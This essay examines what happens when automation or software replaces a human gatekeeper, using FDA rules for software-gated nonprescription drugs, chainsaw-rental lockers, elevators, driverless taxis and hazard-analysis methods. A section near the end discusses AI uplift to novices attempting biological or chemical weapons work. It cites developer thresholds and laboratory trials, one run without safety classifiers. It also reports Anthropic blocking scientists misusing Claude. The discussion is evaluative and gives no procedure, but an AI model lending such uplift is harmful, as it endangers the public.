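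| Human-factors validation | Can each group of users carry out the critical tasks with the final design? | A user makes a mistake that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent |

FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) recommends improving the label through repeated testing before starting the main actual-use trial. If the company substantially changes the label afterwards, the trial may no longer be valid because its participants used different instructions.

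Label comprehension and self-selection are easy to confuse, but a person can pass a test of comprehension and still fail one of self-selection. For example, a man with liver disease may understand the label's warning that people with liver disease should not take the drug, and buy it anyway because his case seems mild.

A self-selection study tests whether people can tell if a product is meant for them, so it has to include people who should not use it. The FDA wants these studies to exclude very few people, such as those who cannot read English, and expects the share of participants with low literacy to match the national share. A self-selection study of Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, would have included people who were already ill, to see whether they could tell that Tessa was not meant for them.

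In 2015, Pfizer dropped its plan to sell a low dose of Lipitor, another statin, without a prescription because of the results of an actual-use study. Too few of the roughly 1,200 participants had checked their cholesterol and then acted correctly on the result.

Unlike the drug studies, human-factors validation has no pass mark. The FDA recommends that at least 15 people from each distinct user group use the finished product in realistic conditions without help. Observers record every error and near miss on the critical tasks, then ask the participants what went wrong. Even one serious error can require a new design. If both nurses and patients will use a device, the company should test at least 15 of each, because good results from nurses are weak evidence that patients can use it safely.

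Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a fraction p of users would make a certain mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, which is 79% for a mistake that one user in ten makes and 14% for one that one in a hundred makes. The use-related risk analysis comes first because the company needs to think of rare but dangerous mistakes that observers will probably never see.

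### What the FDA demands when software is the gatekeeper

US law requires a prescription for any drug that is not safe without a practitioner's supervision. A drug may need supervision because it is toxic or because of the "collateral measures" needed to use it safely. In its 2024 rule, the FDA lists examples of measures that a layperson cannot perform, such as taking a proper medical history, ordering the right tests and making a diagnosis. The list is an unusually clear written account of the gatekeeping that comes with a professional role. The FDA justifies the rule by arguing that software can now do some of these things.

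Until then, the FDA could approve a nonprescription drug only if the label alone told people enough to choose and use it properly. The rule also lets the agency approve a drug whose buyers must first meet an "additional condition for nonprescription use". In the FDA's example of an imaginary Drug X, buyers answer questions on a secure website, software calculates their risk of a serious side effect, and only those with an acceptable score can buy the drug.

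A company that wants to use this route has to do several things:

- It must show that the label alone is not enough, usually with studies of consumers.
- It must show that the condition works, so that people who go through it choose or use the drug correctly.
- It must specify the questions and the answers that let a buyer through.
- It must make sure that nobody can get the drug without meeting the condition, even when the website or kiosk is down.
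- It must add safeguards against people who pretend to be someone the drug suits.
- It must report each failure of the condition within 15 days of obtaining the basic facts, even if nobody was hurt.

Many companies complained that the first requirement would force them to run a label study and have it fail before they could start developing the software. The FDA replied that the evidence could come from other sources, but it kept the requirement because an unnecessary check would stop people from getting a drug they could safely choose on their own.

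The rule also requires a company that wants to change an approved condition to apply to the FDA or, for some changes, to describe the change in an annual report. Under a similar rule, there would at least have been a document to settle the dispute over whether NEDA knew about Tessa's generative feature.

Pharmacists wanted a human check as well, and many comments on the proposed rule asked the FDA to require a conversation with a pharmacist before each sale. The FDA refused because, if the condition works, the extra step only makes the drug harder to get. NCPA (2026), which represents community pharmacists, has since asked again for such drugs to be sold only in licensed pharmacies. Its members would gain from this, but a pharmacist could also notice a confused or very young buyer who had passed the questionnaire. The FDA does allow the prescription version of a drug to stay on sale, so people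 who can't use the software can still see a doctor.

### No approvals yet

The rule took effect in May 2025, after a regulatory freeze by the new administration had delayed it. As of late November 2026, the FDA stated in *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* that it had approved no drug with an additional condition. The statin application is so far not on the market, despite its good results, though no refusal seems to have become public.

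One reason may be cost. The FDA estimates that developing a nonprescription drug costs $47.3 million with an additional condition and $31.1 million without one. CHPA (2024), the trade association for makers of nonprescription medicines, argues that companies have less incentive to use the new route because the prescription version can stay on the market, and cheap generic copies could compete with the new product. The FDA answers that moving a drug to nonprescription status raises a company's revenue by an average of about $112 million a year. That average comes from drugs that needed no additional condition, so it may be too high for drugs that need one.

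Companies also want to know more precisely what evidence the FDA will accept. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* reports that the agency has not substantially updated its advice on label comprehension and self-selection studies in more than a decade. In December 2025, the FDA asked the public how to increase access to nonprescription drugs. FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) suggested that the agency may have asked partly because there were few new products. The FDA held a public meeting in April 2026. A new law requires it to issue clearer guidance by May 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA to publish guidance*.

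It is too early to call the rule a failure, because a company that began its studies in 2025 may well still be running them. But nobody yet knows how well software controls access to a drug that anyone can try to buy.

### Volunteers and real buyers

A trial's headline figure can look good even if the product would let many unsuitable people through. Take an invented application that accepts 90% of the people a drug suits and turns away 95% of those it does not suit. Only the visitors differ between the two columns:

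| | Visitors like a trial's volunteers | Visitors to a public website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of visitors whom the drug suits | 80% | 10% |
| Share for whom the application is right | 91% | 94.5% |
| Share of accepted buyers whom the drug does not suit | 1.4% | 33% |

In the second column, the application correctly accepts 9% of all visitors (0.10 × 0.90) and wrongly accepts 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), so a third of its buyers should not have the drug. Its overall accuracy still rises slightly, because most visitors are unsuitable and it turns most of them away. A regulator should therefore ask for the last row, calculated for the people likely to visit the website, rather than rely on an agreement figure like TACTiC's 90%.

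The FDA cites an estimate that about 60% of purchases of a newly nonprescription drug come from people who had never taken it by prescription. The agency mentions this to reassure companies that they will find new customers, but it also means that experience with prescription patients, however long, covers less than half of purchases.

Volunteers probably also behave better than buyers, because they have agreed to take part in a study and know that somebody will check what they do. A company could reduce this difference by recruiting people who click on an advertisement for the drug and contacting them as rarely as safety allows.

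### False answers

The statin application had to rely on the numbers that people typed in, whereas a doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure and look up old test results. Many wrong entries will be honest mistakes, such as an old cholesterol result or a forgotten medicine. Some people will lie to get the drug, and someone the application has just refused can often guess which answer to change.

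The FDA suggests bot detection, a unique identity for each user, and a statement from the user that their answers are true. A unique identity is probably the most useful, because the software can then detect when someone reports liver disease one day and denies it the next. Users can lie in the statement, just as a young rider can lie when Waymo calls.

Trials can measure whether people answer the software truthfully, but volunteers have little reason to lie when they can get the same drug from a doctor at little cost. A tougher test would let people whom the software has refused try again, then compare their second set of answers with their medical records and a blood test. It would also help to test people who had already decided to buy the drug.

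The buyer may not be the person who takes the drug. The FDA accepts that a caregiver may answer the questions for a child or an older adult. It also warns people not to take such a drug just because a family member bought it. Once the drug is at home, the only protection left is its label, which must carry a warning on a yellow banner, even though the company will already have shown that the label alone is not enough.

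### Harms too rare for a trial

If none of 1,196 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. Statins can very occasionally cause severe muscle breakdown. If this happens to roughly one user in 10,000 each year, a six-month trial of TACTiC's size would have about a 6% chance of including even one case, while a million buyers would suffer about 100 cases a year.

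Statins are a relatively easy drug to start with, because doctors have prescribed them for decades and their rare harms are well known. It is uncertain how much more often these harms occur among people a doctor would have turned away, because prescription records contain few such people. Elevator records likewise contained few children riding alone while attendants were still at work.

The FDA's 15-day reports are meant to catch problems that trials miss. Companies asked the FDA to let them report only failures that had harmed someone or were likely to, and to combine failures with the same cause. The FDA refused both. If the software miscalculates a risk score and wrongly turns a buyer away, the company has to report it, because the same fault could later approve someone who should be turned away. The rule is sensible, and coding platforms and chatbot companies could copy it.

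Reporting works best for faults in the software. When a buyer lies and gets the drug, the website has worked as the FDA approved, so the company may see nothing to report. The company would probably find out only if the drug injured the buyer and the buyer admitted lying.

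## Predicting who will move into a role

Before a company can run a self-selection study like the FDA's, somebody has to list the people who should not use the product. For a drug, doctors can supply most of that list. A company that removes a driver or a shop clerk has no such list, so it has to work out who the driver or clerk was keeping away.

It can do this in five steps:

1. List everything the departing operator does, using observation and interviews as well as the job description.
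2. List what kept other people out of the role, such as skill, a licence, age, price, embarrassment or the operator's presence.
3. For each barrier that automation removes, name the people behind it and what they would gain by entering.
4. Look for early signs of these people in pilots, complaints, shared accounts and comparable services.
5. Estimate each group's share of future uses, as a range.

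Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a real project, though research on automation supports several of the steps. As an example, suppose a chainsaw rental shop plans to replace its counter clerk with lockers that customers open with a phone app.

### What the clerk does

The clerk's job description covers taking payment, handing over the saw and checking it when it comes back. Someone who spent a Saturday behind the counter would also see the clerk ask customers what they want to cut, show beginners how to start the saw, and occasionally persuade someone to hire a professional or turn away a customer who smells of beer.

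Written procedures can't cover every possibility, as Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), so employers rely on operators to fill the gaps. A list that the shop copies from its procedures will miss this work. Bainbridge also noted that the tasks designers cannot automate stay with the operator, as "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has planned or supported.

Bainbridge's plants still had an operator to do the leftover tasks, but the hire shop no longer has a clerk, so they fall to the customer, who may not know they exist. The owner can check for this by writing next to each task who will do it after the change. Any task marked "the customer" or "nobody" needs attention. "An employee watching by camera" is not much better, because vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more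 than about half an hour.

The observer should also visit at awkward times. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Someone who visited only by day would have misunderstood how the plant ran.

Interviews can cover events too rare to observe, such as the last time a 14-year-old tried to rent a saw. But memories are unreliable, and a clerk who is about to lose the job may exaggerate its importance or refuse to help. It would be better to have the clerk note every refused rental and every beginner for a few weeks before the lockers arrive, since this takes almost no effort and the shop cannot collect the information afterward.

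### What kept other people out

The next two steps fit in one table. For the hire shop, it might look like this:

| Barrier | At the counter | With lockers | Who was behind it | What they would gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | The clerk looks at the customer | The app trusts the account | Teenagers with a parent's account | Paid garden work, or a dare |
| Embarrassment | Beginners have to admit that they are beginners | Nobody asks | Adults who have never used a saw | A much cheaper way to remove a tree |
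| The clerk's presence | The clerk can smell alcohol | No check | People who have been drinking | Finishing the job that evening |
| Opening hours | The shop closes at five | Always open | People who work all day | Not having to take time off |
| Price | $60 a day | $60 a day | People who can't afford it | Nothing changes |

Age limits and licences are the easiest barriers to find because they are written down, but embarrassment, which is unwritten, may keep out more people than the age limit does. One change can also remove several barriers at once, as it does here, because the clerk both enforced the age limit and was the person beginners felt embarrassed in front of.

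If automation removes the operator and nobody else enforced a rule, the deployer should count that rule as removed, even if it stays in the terms of service. The shop can keep its minimum age of 18, but without a clerk, most of the teenagers it keeps out will be those who choose to obey the rule.

The last column separates the people who could enter the role from those who probably will. Almost anybody could open a locker, so a list of everybody who could is useless. Adults with a tree to remove and a $900 quote from a tree surgeon have a strong reason to open one, so they belong near the top of the list.

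### Foreseeable misuse in the machinery standard

The international machinery standard, ISO 12100 (2010), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, the term used earlier in discussing the elevator gap. Designers must account for any misuse that can result from "readily predictable" human behaviour, whether or not the user is to blame. The standard's examples include carelessness, taking the easiest way to do a job, giving in to pressure to keep a machine running, and the behaviour of children.

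The standard also requires designers to describe the people who will use a machine, including their age, training and physical abilities. Designers must consider people nearby too, even visitors and children who know nothing about the machine's dangers. These requirements make a good checklist for step 3.

However, a description can be right for a machine with an operator and wrong once the operator's job is automated. The standard lists kinds of people to consider but does not explain how to predict which of them will move into the role when a barrier is removed. A deployer could also argue about what "readily predictable" means, since almost any accident looks predictable afterwards. Asking what people would gain helps here, because it is hard to call a use unforeseeable if it would save an ordinary person several hundred dollars.

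### Early signs

*Anticipating the effects of technological change* (Woods and Dekker, 2000) describes how practitioners in established fields repeatedly surprise the designers of new systems by using the new capabilities for their own purposes and working around whatever gets in their way. The paper's examples come from skilled workers, but customers who never encountered the old rules probably adapt at least as freely. A table written in an office will therefore be incomplete, and the deployer needs to watch real use.

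A pilot can be misleading if it starts with the wrong people. In 1983 Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The hire shop could make the same mistake by testing its lockers on regular customers. They would probably have few accidents, because the clerk taught many of them to use a saw. The pilot should be open to new customers from the start, and the shop should analyse their results separately.

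Ordinary business records contain some signs of who is moving into a role. A customer who asks where the fuel goes, or who returns a chainsaw with the wrong fuel in it, has probably never used one before. Tool pickups at two addresses on the same account may mean that several people are sharing it. Support staff often see these signs first, but they may resolve each case without reporting the pattern. An owner who wants to hear about it has to ask them to pass on any questions that a trained operator wouldn't ask.

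Comparable services can give even earlier evidence because they already exist. The best comparison is a service that has lost the same barrier, such as unstaffed lockers in another town. Data from a service that still has its operator can show how many people want to get in, but will underestimate how many would succeed without the operator.

### Estimating shares with ranges

The last step is to put numbers, invented here, into the formula for average risk. The shop has 3,000 chainsaw hires a year and 10 injuries per 100,000 hires, or about one injury every three years, which is too few to learn much from. The lockers release a saw only if its maintenance is up to date, which reduces the risk for experienced customers to 8 per 100,000. Beginners with nobody to teach them have a risk of 40 per 100,000.

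If s is the share of hires by untaught beginners, the lockers break even when

(1 − s) × 8 + s × 40 = 10, so 32s = 2 and s = 1/16, or about 6%.

The owner now needs to know whether s will be above or below 6%. Between 5,000 and 10,000 households nearby have a garden but nobody who has used a chainsaw. Perhaps 1% to 6% of them would rent one in a given year:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
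| Households behind the barrier | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that rents a saw | 1% | 6% |
| New hires by beginners | 50 | 600 |
| Share of all hires | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Average injuries per 100,000 hires | 8.5 | 13.3 |

The range includes the break-even point, so the owner can't yet claim that the lockers are safer than the counter. A single best guess of 4% would have hidden this. The share of households that would rent a saw is the best thing to investigate next, because it is uncertain by a factor of six, while the number of households is uncertain by a factor of two.

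A short pilot could make the second figure more precise if the shop used the app to ask customers how experienced they were, after the hire. If an employee asked them at the lockers, beginners would feel as embarrassed as they did at the counter, and some would stay away.

### Elevators and driverless taxis in hindsight

The first three steps would have revealed the elevator problem before any accident. An observer would have seen the attendant shutting both doors. Little besides the attendant kept children out, since the ride was free, needed no skill and was fun. The first buildings with push buttons might have provided early signs. The shares would have been hardest to estimate, because building owners had no reason to count children riding alone.

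The CPUC, which regulates driverless taxis in California, predicted in 2020 that adults would send children alone in them, but it relied on a rule that drivers had previously helped to enforce. Its 2016 questions to Uber and Lyft suggest that some families already wanted such rides. The fourth and fifth steps would have helped most here. The CPUC could have asked Waymo, from the first month of paid service, how many passengers appeared to be unaccompanied children.

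Hindsight makes these answers easy to get right. Anyone who knows that children died in elevators will put children at the top of the list. An engineer in the 1920s might have listed drunks, burglars, frail passengers and boys riding for fun, and then spent the money on keeping out burglars. A fairer test would give the procedure to a team before a product launches, seal its predictions, and compare them with the actual users a year later. The comparison should count false alarms as well as missed groups, because a team could avoid misses by listing every possible group.

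### When the newcomer endangers other people

A child using an elevator is mostly a danger to themselves, and a beginner with a chainsaw might also hurt a neighbour. Some skills can do far more harm to others, and the difficulty of learning them has kept out people who would use them maliciously. If AI supplies the skill, the people who move into the role may include someone who wants to kill many people.

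Frontier AI developers have written this concern into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at AI that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate STEM degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In an earlier version, Anthropic explained that this ability "could greatly increase the number of actors" who could cause such damage.

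OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of risk for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second tier if it gives "novice actors" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

Both companies have in effect done steps 2 and 3, since they identify expertise as the barrier and name the people behind it. They do not estimate how many of these people would try. That is understandable, because nobody can survey would-be attackers, and one successful attack could be a catastrophe. The number of people still matters, as a simple formula shows:

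expected successes = people with access × share who would try × chance of success

A low success rate among novices is not reassuring by itself, because there may be far more novices than specialists. In an invented example that describes no real weapon, 10,000 specialists have a dangerous skill, one person in 100,000 would misuse it, and a specialist who tries succeeds half the time. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.05. If an AI system then makes the skill available to 10 million people, and those who try to misuse it succeed only 1% of the time, the expected number is 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 1, or twenty times as many.

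A developer whose model crosses the threshold needs another barrier to replace expertise. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It expects this to require precautions against theft of the model, along with either restrictions that users can't reliably get around or quick detection of misuse. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. A change in who uses the model would be a natural one to include.

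These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its separate Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### The trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others could use only the internet. The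 models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

The AI did not significantly help people complete the core set of three tasks, which was the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got somewhat further through most of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

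So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Most earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten.

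Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the trial's AI group and 12% of its internet group would succeed. These predictions were about five times the actual rate for the AI group and nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group. Because specialists can be this wrong about what beginners will manage, a deployer's estimates in step 5 should have wide ranges.

AI made a much larger difference in work on a computer. *Threshold Exceedance* lists a study of 57 novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In that study, novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Lack of expertise therefore seems to be a weak barrier to the digital part of such work,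 so the physical part matters more.

The physical barrier may be weaker than the laboratory trial suggested. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' conversations with the AI. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a planning step that needed only a computer. In one task, the original records implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and that 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. The new analysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, so up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded at the hands-on stage.

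Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They also handle badly worded questions better, which matters especially for novices, who often don't know what to ask. The trial is good evidence about models from mid-2025, but a developer should not use it to argue that current models give novices little help. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the whole trial with 2026 models.

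The participants also differed somewhat from the people the thresholds describe. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and nearly a fifth studied humanities or other subjects outside science and technology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but they could test this on only one task and had excluded anyone with much experience.

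If the suggestion is right, the newcomers who get furthest will be those who were already close to the barrier. The same could be true of people who use coding agents. Someone who has written a few spreadsheet formulas may attempt more than someone who has never written any. A deployer who tests only complete beginners could miss this group.

### What the procedure will miss

Some groups will not occur to anyone. The hire shop might never think of a school sending a pupil to collect tools for a woodwork class. Several people with different backgrounds will think of more groups than one engineer would, and they should include a former operator.

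Naming one group can also draw attention away from another. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. These scientists were not the novices covered by Anthropic's first threshold, but Anthropic had also considered experts, and its policy has a second threshold for well-resourced teams. A developer with only a threshold for novices might have overlooked experts.

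Other groups start using a product long after its release. In Los Angeles, parents learned that they were unlikely to get caught sending a child alone in a Waymo. A pilot of a few weeks would end before such knowledge spread. The deployer should repeat the last three steps whenever it removes another barrier, such as by cutting the price or entering a new city. It should also set a fixed date for a review, because word of mouth can change who uses a product even if the company does nothing.

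Commercial pressure may be the hardest obstacle to predicting who will move into a role, because a manager may conclude that it is safer not to find out. A company that finds children among its users may have to turn away paying customers, and it may take on legal duties, as under California's chatbot law. A written prediction can also end up in court, as Otis's memos did.

A regulator can reduce this temptation by requiring every company to produce an estimate, so that honest companies are not the only ones with an awkward document. It could also treat a company as if it knew whatever a reasonable search would have found.

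Companies do predict who their new users will be, but they do it to plan sales. The hire shop's business plan probably includes an estimate of how many first-time tool renters the lockers will attract. Replit promoted its coding agent to people who could not code. If a company expects beginners in its sales forecast but assumes experienced users in its safety case, one of the two documents is wrong.

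## Putting the new occupants into the hazard analysis

The prediction procedure gives a deployer a list of people who may move into a role. To protect them, someone must still work out what could happen to each group and what to do about it. Two established methods of hazard analysis, HAZOP and STPA, can do this with small changes. A driverless taxi is a good example because a ride has several steps and a human driver used to do something at most of them.

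### HAZOP: varying the occupant

Chemical plants have used HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, since about the 1970s. Analysts combine a quantity such as temperature or flow with a guide word such as "more" or "reverse", and ask what would happen. For example, "reverse" and "flow" suggest a product running backwards through a pipe. Analysts use the guide words to consider things they would otherwise skip.

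To cover a change of occupants, the analysts vary the person in the same way:

1. Split the use into steps, such as booking, boarding, riding and getting out.
2. Write down whom the design assumes at each step. For the taxi, this might be an adult of ordinary size who is awake and has used the service before.
3. Combine each attribute of that person (age, size, training, attention) with each guide word (none, less, more, other than).
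4. For every combination that could really happen, record the causes, the consequences, the existing protection and any further action needed.
5. Keep a separate list of everything the team assumed along the way, so that somebody with the right knowledge can confirm it.

For the last step of a taxi ride, part of the result might look like this:

| Attribute and guide word | Who it could be | What could happen on arrival |
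| --- | --- | --- |
| Age: less | An eight-year-old alone | The child gets out on the traffic side |
| Age: more | A frail 90-year-old | The car leaves before the passenger is clear of it |
| Size: less | A toddler asleep on the back seat | The seat sensor registers an empty seat, and the car drives to its next customer |
| Training: none | A tourist on a first ride | The passenger cannot find the manual door release when the power fails |
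| Attention: none | Someone drunk or unconscious | The car cannot tell a nap from a medical emergency |
| Attention: other than | Someone reading a phone | The passenger opens the door into a cyclist |

The team can cross out meaningless combinations, such as "no age". A bigger problem is that the method varies one attribute at a time, while a lone eight-year-old is also small, untrained and easily distracted. Four attributes and four guide words give 16 combinations per step, but varying the attributes in pairs gives 96. Combining deviations only for groups already on the deployer's list is more practical.

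*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes how a similar method was used on three robots, one of which helps patients in elderly care centres to stand up and walk. The standing-up task has nine conditions, for example that the robot is in front of the patient and that the patient holds both handles. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations. For example, applying "no" to the robot's position gives a case where the robot is in the wrong place when the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall.

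The work was manageable. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, even though one analyst considered 2,520 deviations for the robot that had the most. But only one of the nine conditions describes the patient, and it covers only acceptable physiological readings. An analyst could work through all 54 deviations and never think of a visiting grandchild who pulls on the handles. Guide words can only vary what the team has written down, so the description of the assumed person in step 2 matters most.

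### STPA: finding the actions nobody supplies

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with control actions, the commands and interventions that keep a system out of danger. The analyst draws who controls what, including the people, and considers four ways each action could be unsafe:

- Nobody supplies it when the system needs it.
- Somebody supplies it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
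- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analyst then looks for causes, such as missing information, confusing instructions or a wrong idea of how the system works, and turns them into requirements that engineers can test.

If automation has removed an operator, the analyst should draw the system with and without that person, and ask who now supplies each of the operator's actions. For an imaginary taxi service, the answers might be:

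| What the driver did | Who does it now | How it could become unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused to take a small child alone | A camera and a remote agent | The agent believes a false answer |
| Waited until everyone had a belt on | The car, using belt sensors | The belt is fastened behind the child's back |
| Helped a frail passenger out | Nobody | The passenger falls |
| Waited until someone met the child | A parent watching an app | The car leaves before the parent notices a problem |

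In the old elevators, starting the car was one of the attendant's control actions. Push buttons transferred it to someone who could not see the gap between the doors. An analyst using HAZOP might have identified the hazard of a child in the gap, but one using STPA would also find that whoever starts the car needs to know whether the gap is empty.

Reassigning an action can also change who can use the system. The law often makes the driver responsible for fastening children in properly. Safe Kids' *WHO WILL BE RESPONSIBLE FOR CHILDREN IN AVs?* recommends giving this duty to a responsible adult in the vehicle, identified for each trip. But Safe Kids also notes that children who need child seats could then never travel alone. If the adult may leave after fastening the straps, the law needs further rules, and somebody has to undo the straps at the destination. TRL's *XPR135 Driver Duties in Automated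 Passenger Services* extends the question to all passengers, including disabled people, on British services with no driver or attendant aboard.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that supports patients during breast X-rays. Some patients lack the upper-body strength to hold the required position, and staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. The robot is therefore meant to bring in patients whom the old procedure excluded. Each patient would use it only about once every three years, too rarely to become practised.

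The team first examined each step of the procedure using a method related to HAZOP. It then used STPA to list unsafe human actions and labelled each as the radiographer's or the patient's. The radiographer might approve a movement too early or trust the machine too much. The patient might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or fail to report pain. These errors need different remedies, such as staged confirmations for the radiographer and an easy way for the patient to stop the robot.

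Stefanakos and colleagues also wrote requirements that depend less on either person's timing. The arms cannot move until the system has confirmed the patient's posture and readiness, and it must check again after an interruption. Through the analysis, the researchers added seven requirements to the original 19 and tightened many of those. They had tried the prototype on a mannequin and a member of their own team, so there is no evidence yet about injuries. Separating the roles is still useful because, if a hospital later wanted to run MammoBot without a radiographer, the actions marked as the radiographer's would be the first to reassign.

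### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 (UL, 2023) is a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. According to its scope statement, developers must consider how people in different roles add to the risk or reduce it. The roles include occupants, pedestrians, cargo handlers, maintainers and inspectors. Developers must cover these people's actions and omissions, whether accidental or malicious, as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

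The rule about exclusions is especially relevant when the occupants change. A developer may exclude a situation from the vehicle's operating conditions, but must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In the standard's example, a company that excludes snow must still explain what the vehicle will do if snow falls unexpectedly during a trip, and show that this will be rare enough.

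A ban on unaccompanied minors is a similar exclusion. By the same reasoning, a taxi company would have to do more than set a minimum age in its terms of service. It would have to explain what happens when it discovers a ten-year-old halfway through a ride, how often this will happen, and where a child goes after being refused a ride.

The UL standard's scope statement lists people by role and mentions children only to leave child seats and child locks to other standards. Developers therefore have to consider ages and abilities themselves, and UL expects them to add to its lists of topics. The standard does not cover checks on whether an occupant about to take over driving is qualified, mentally capable and sitting in the right place. That exclusion is reasonable for a standard about full autonomy, but it leaves a child behind the wheel of a dual-mode car partly outside the standard. US crash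 standards do not require child protection in the driver's seat either.

An independent assessor has to review the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may work for the same company as the development team and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the team assess its technical substance. An assessor would probably notice if a taxi company's case lacked any claim about children riding alone, but might miss weak evidence for such a claim.

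### Choosing a control

After finding a hazard, the deployer has roughly five options:

| Control | Main cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design for the weakest likely occupant | Engineering work, and sometimes a less useful product | The real occupant is weaker than the one the designer imagined |
| Exclude the group | Its members lose the benefit | They get in anyway and hide who they are |
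| Detect its members and stop them | Wrongly stopped users, and everyone's privacy | It misses some people, who may tell others how they passed |
| Restore a human | Wages and slower service | The person is absent, tired or watching too many screens |
| Admit the group openly, with safeguards | Special accounts, trained support and legal duties | More people come than the safeguards can protect |

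A deployer should usually try changing the design first, because a safer design works even when the deployer doesn't know who is there. A space guard that cost about $90 protected every child who opened an elevator door, and adults lost nothing. Design is less attractive when the product's value depends on the dangerous part, as with a chainsaw, which probably couldn't cut down a tree if it were safe for an unsupervised ten-year-old.

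Exclusion is easy for the company because other people bear most of the burden. The proposed sensor for the driver's seat would have shut out some small adults, and a taxi ban leaves some teenagers with worse ways to get home. Exclusion works better when the legitimate users are few and can prove who they are. For example, OpenAI limits its strongest tools for cyber defence and the life sciences to vetted experts and researchers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

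Openly admitting minors can reduce injuries even if it attracts more of them. Suppose minors secretly use a machine alone 5,000 times a month, at a risk of 40 injuries per million uses, or 0.2 injuries a month. If the company admits them openly, their use doubles, but supervision and special settings cut the risk to 10 per million, so injuries fall to 0.1 a month. If the safeguards had cut the risk only to 25 per million, injuries would have risen to 0.25 a month. When use doubles, the safeguards have to more than halve the risk per use to reduce the total number of injuries.

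### What a detector does to the numbers

The invented machine from the average-risk formula shows what detection can achieve. Adults suffer 1 injury per million uses and lone minors suffer 40. Suppose there are 100,000 uses a month, 5% of them by lone minors, so the average risk without a detector is 2.95 per million. A detector catches 90% of the minors and wrongly stops 5% of the adults:

- Of 5,000 minors, it stops 4,500 and misses 500.
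- Of 95,000 adults, it stops 4,750 and lets 90,250 through.

The average risk per remaining use is

(90,250 × 1 + 500 × 40) ÷ 90,750 ≈ 1.2 injuries per million.

This is less than half the risk without the detector, and lower than the 2 per million when the machine had an operator. However, more than half of the people the detector stops are adults. It classifies 95% of adults correctly, but there are 19 times as many adults as minors, so the 5% of adults it misclassifies outnumber the minors it stops.

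The results depend on both the detector and the share of minors:

| Share of minors | Minors caught | Adults wrongly stopped | Minors missed | Number of adults stopped | Average risk per million remaining uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 500 | 4,750 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 70% | 1% | 1,500 | 950 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 98% | 20% | 100 | 19,000 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 100 | 4,950 | 1.04 |
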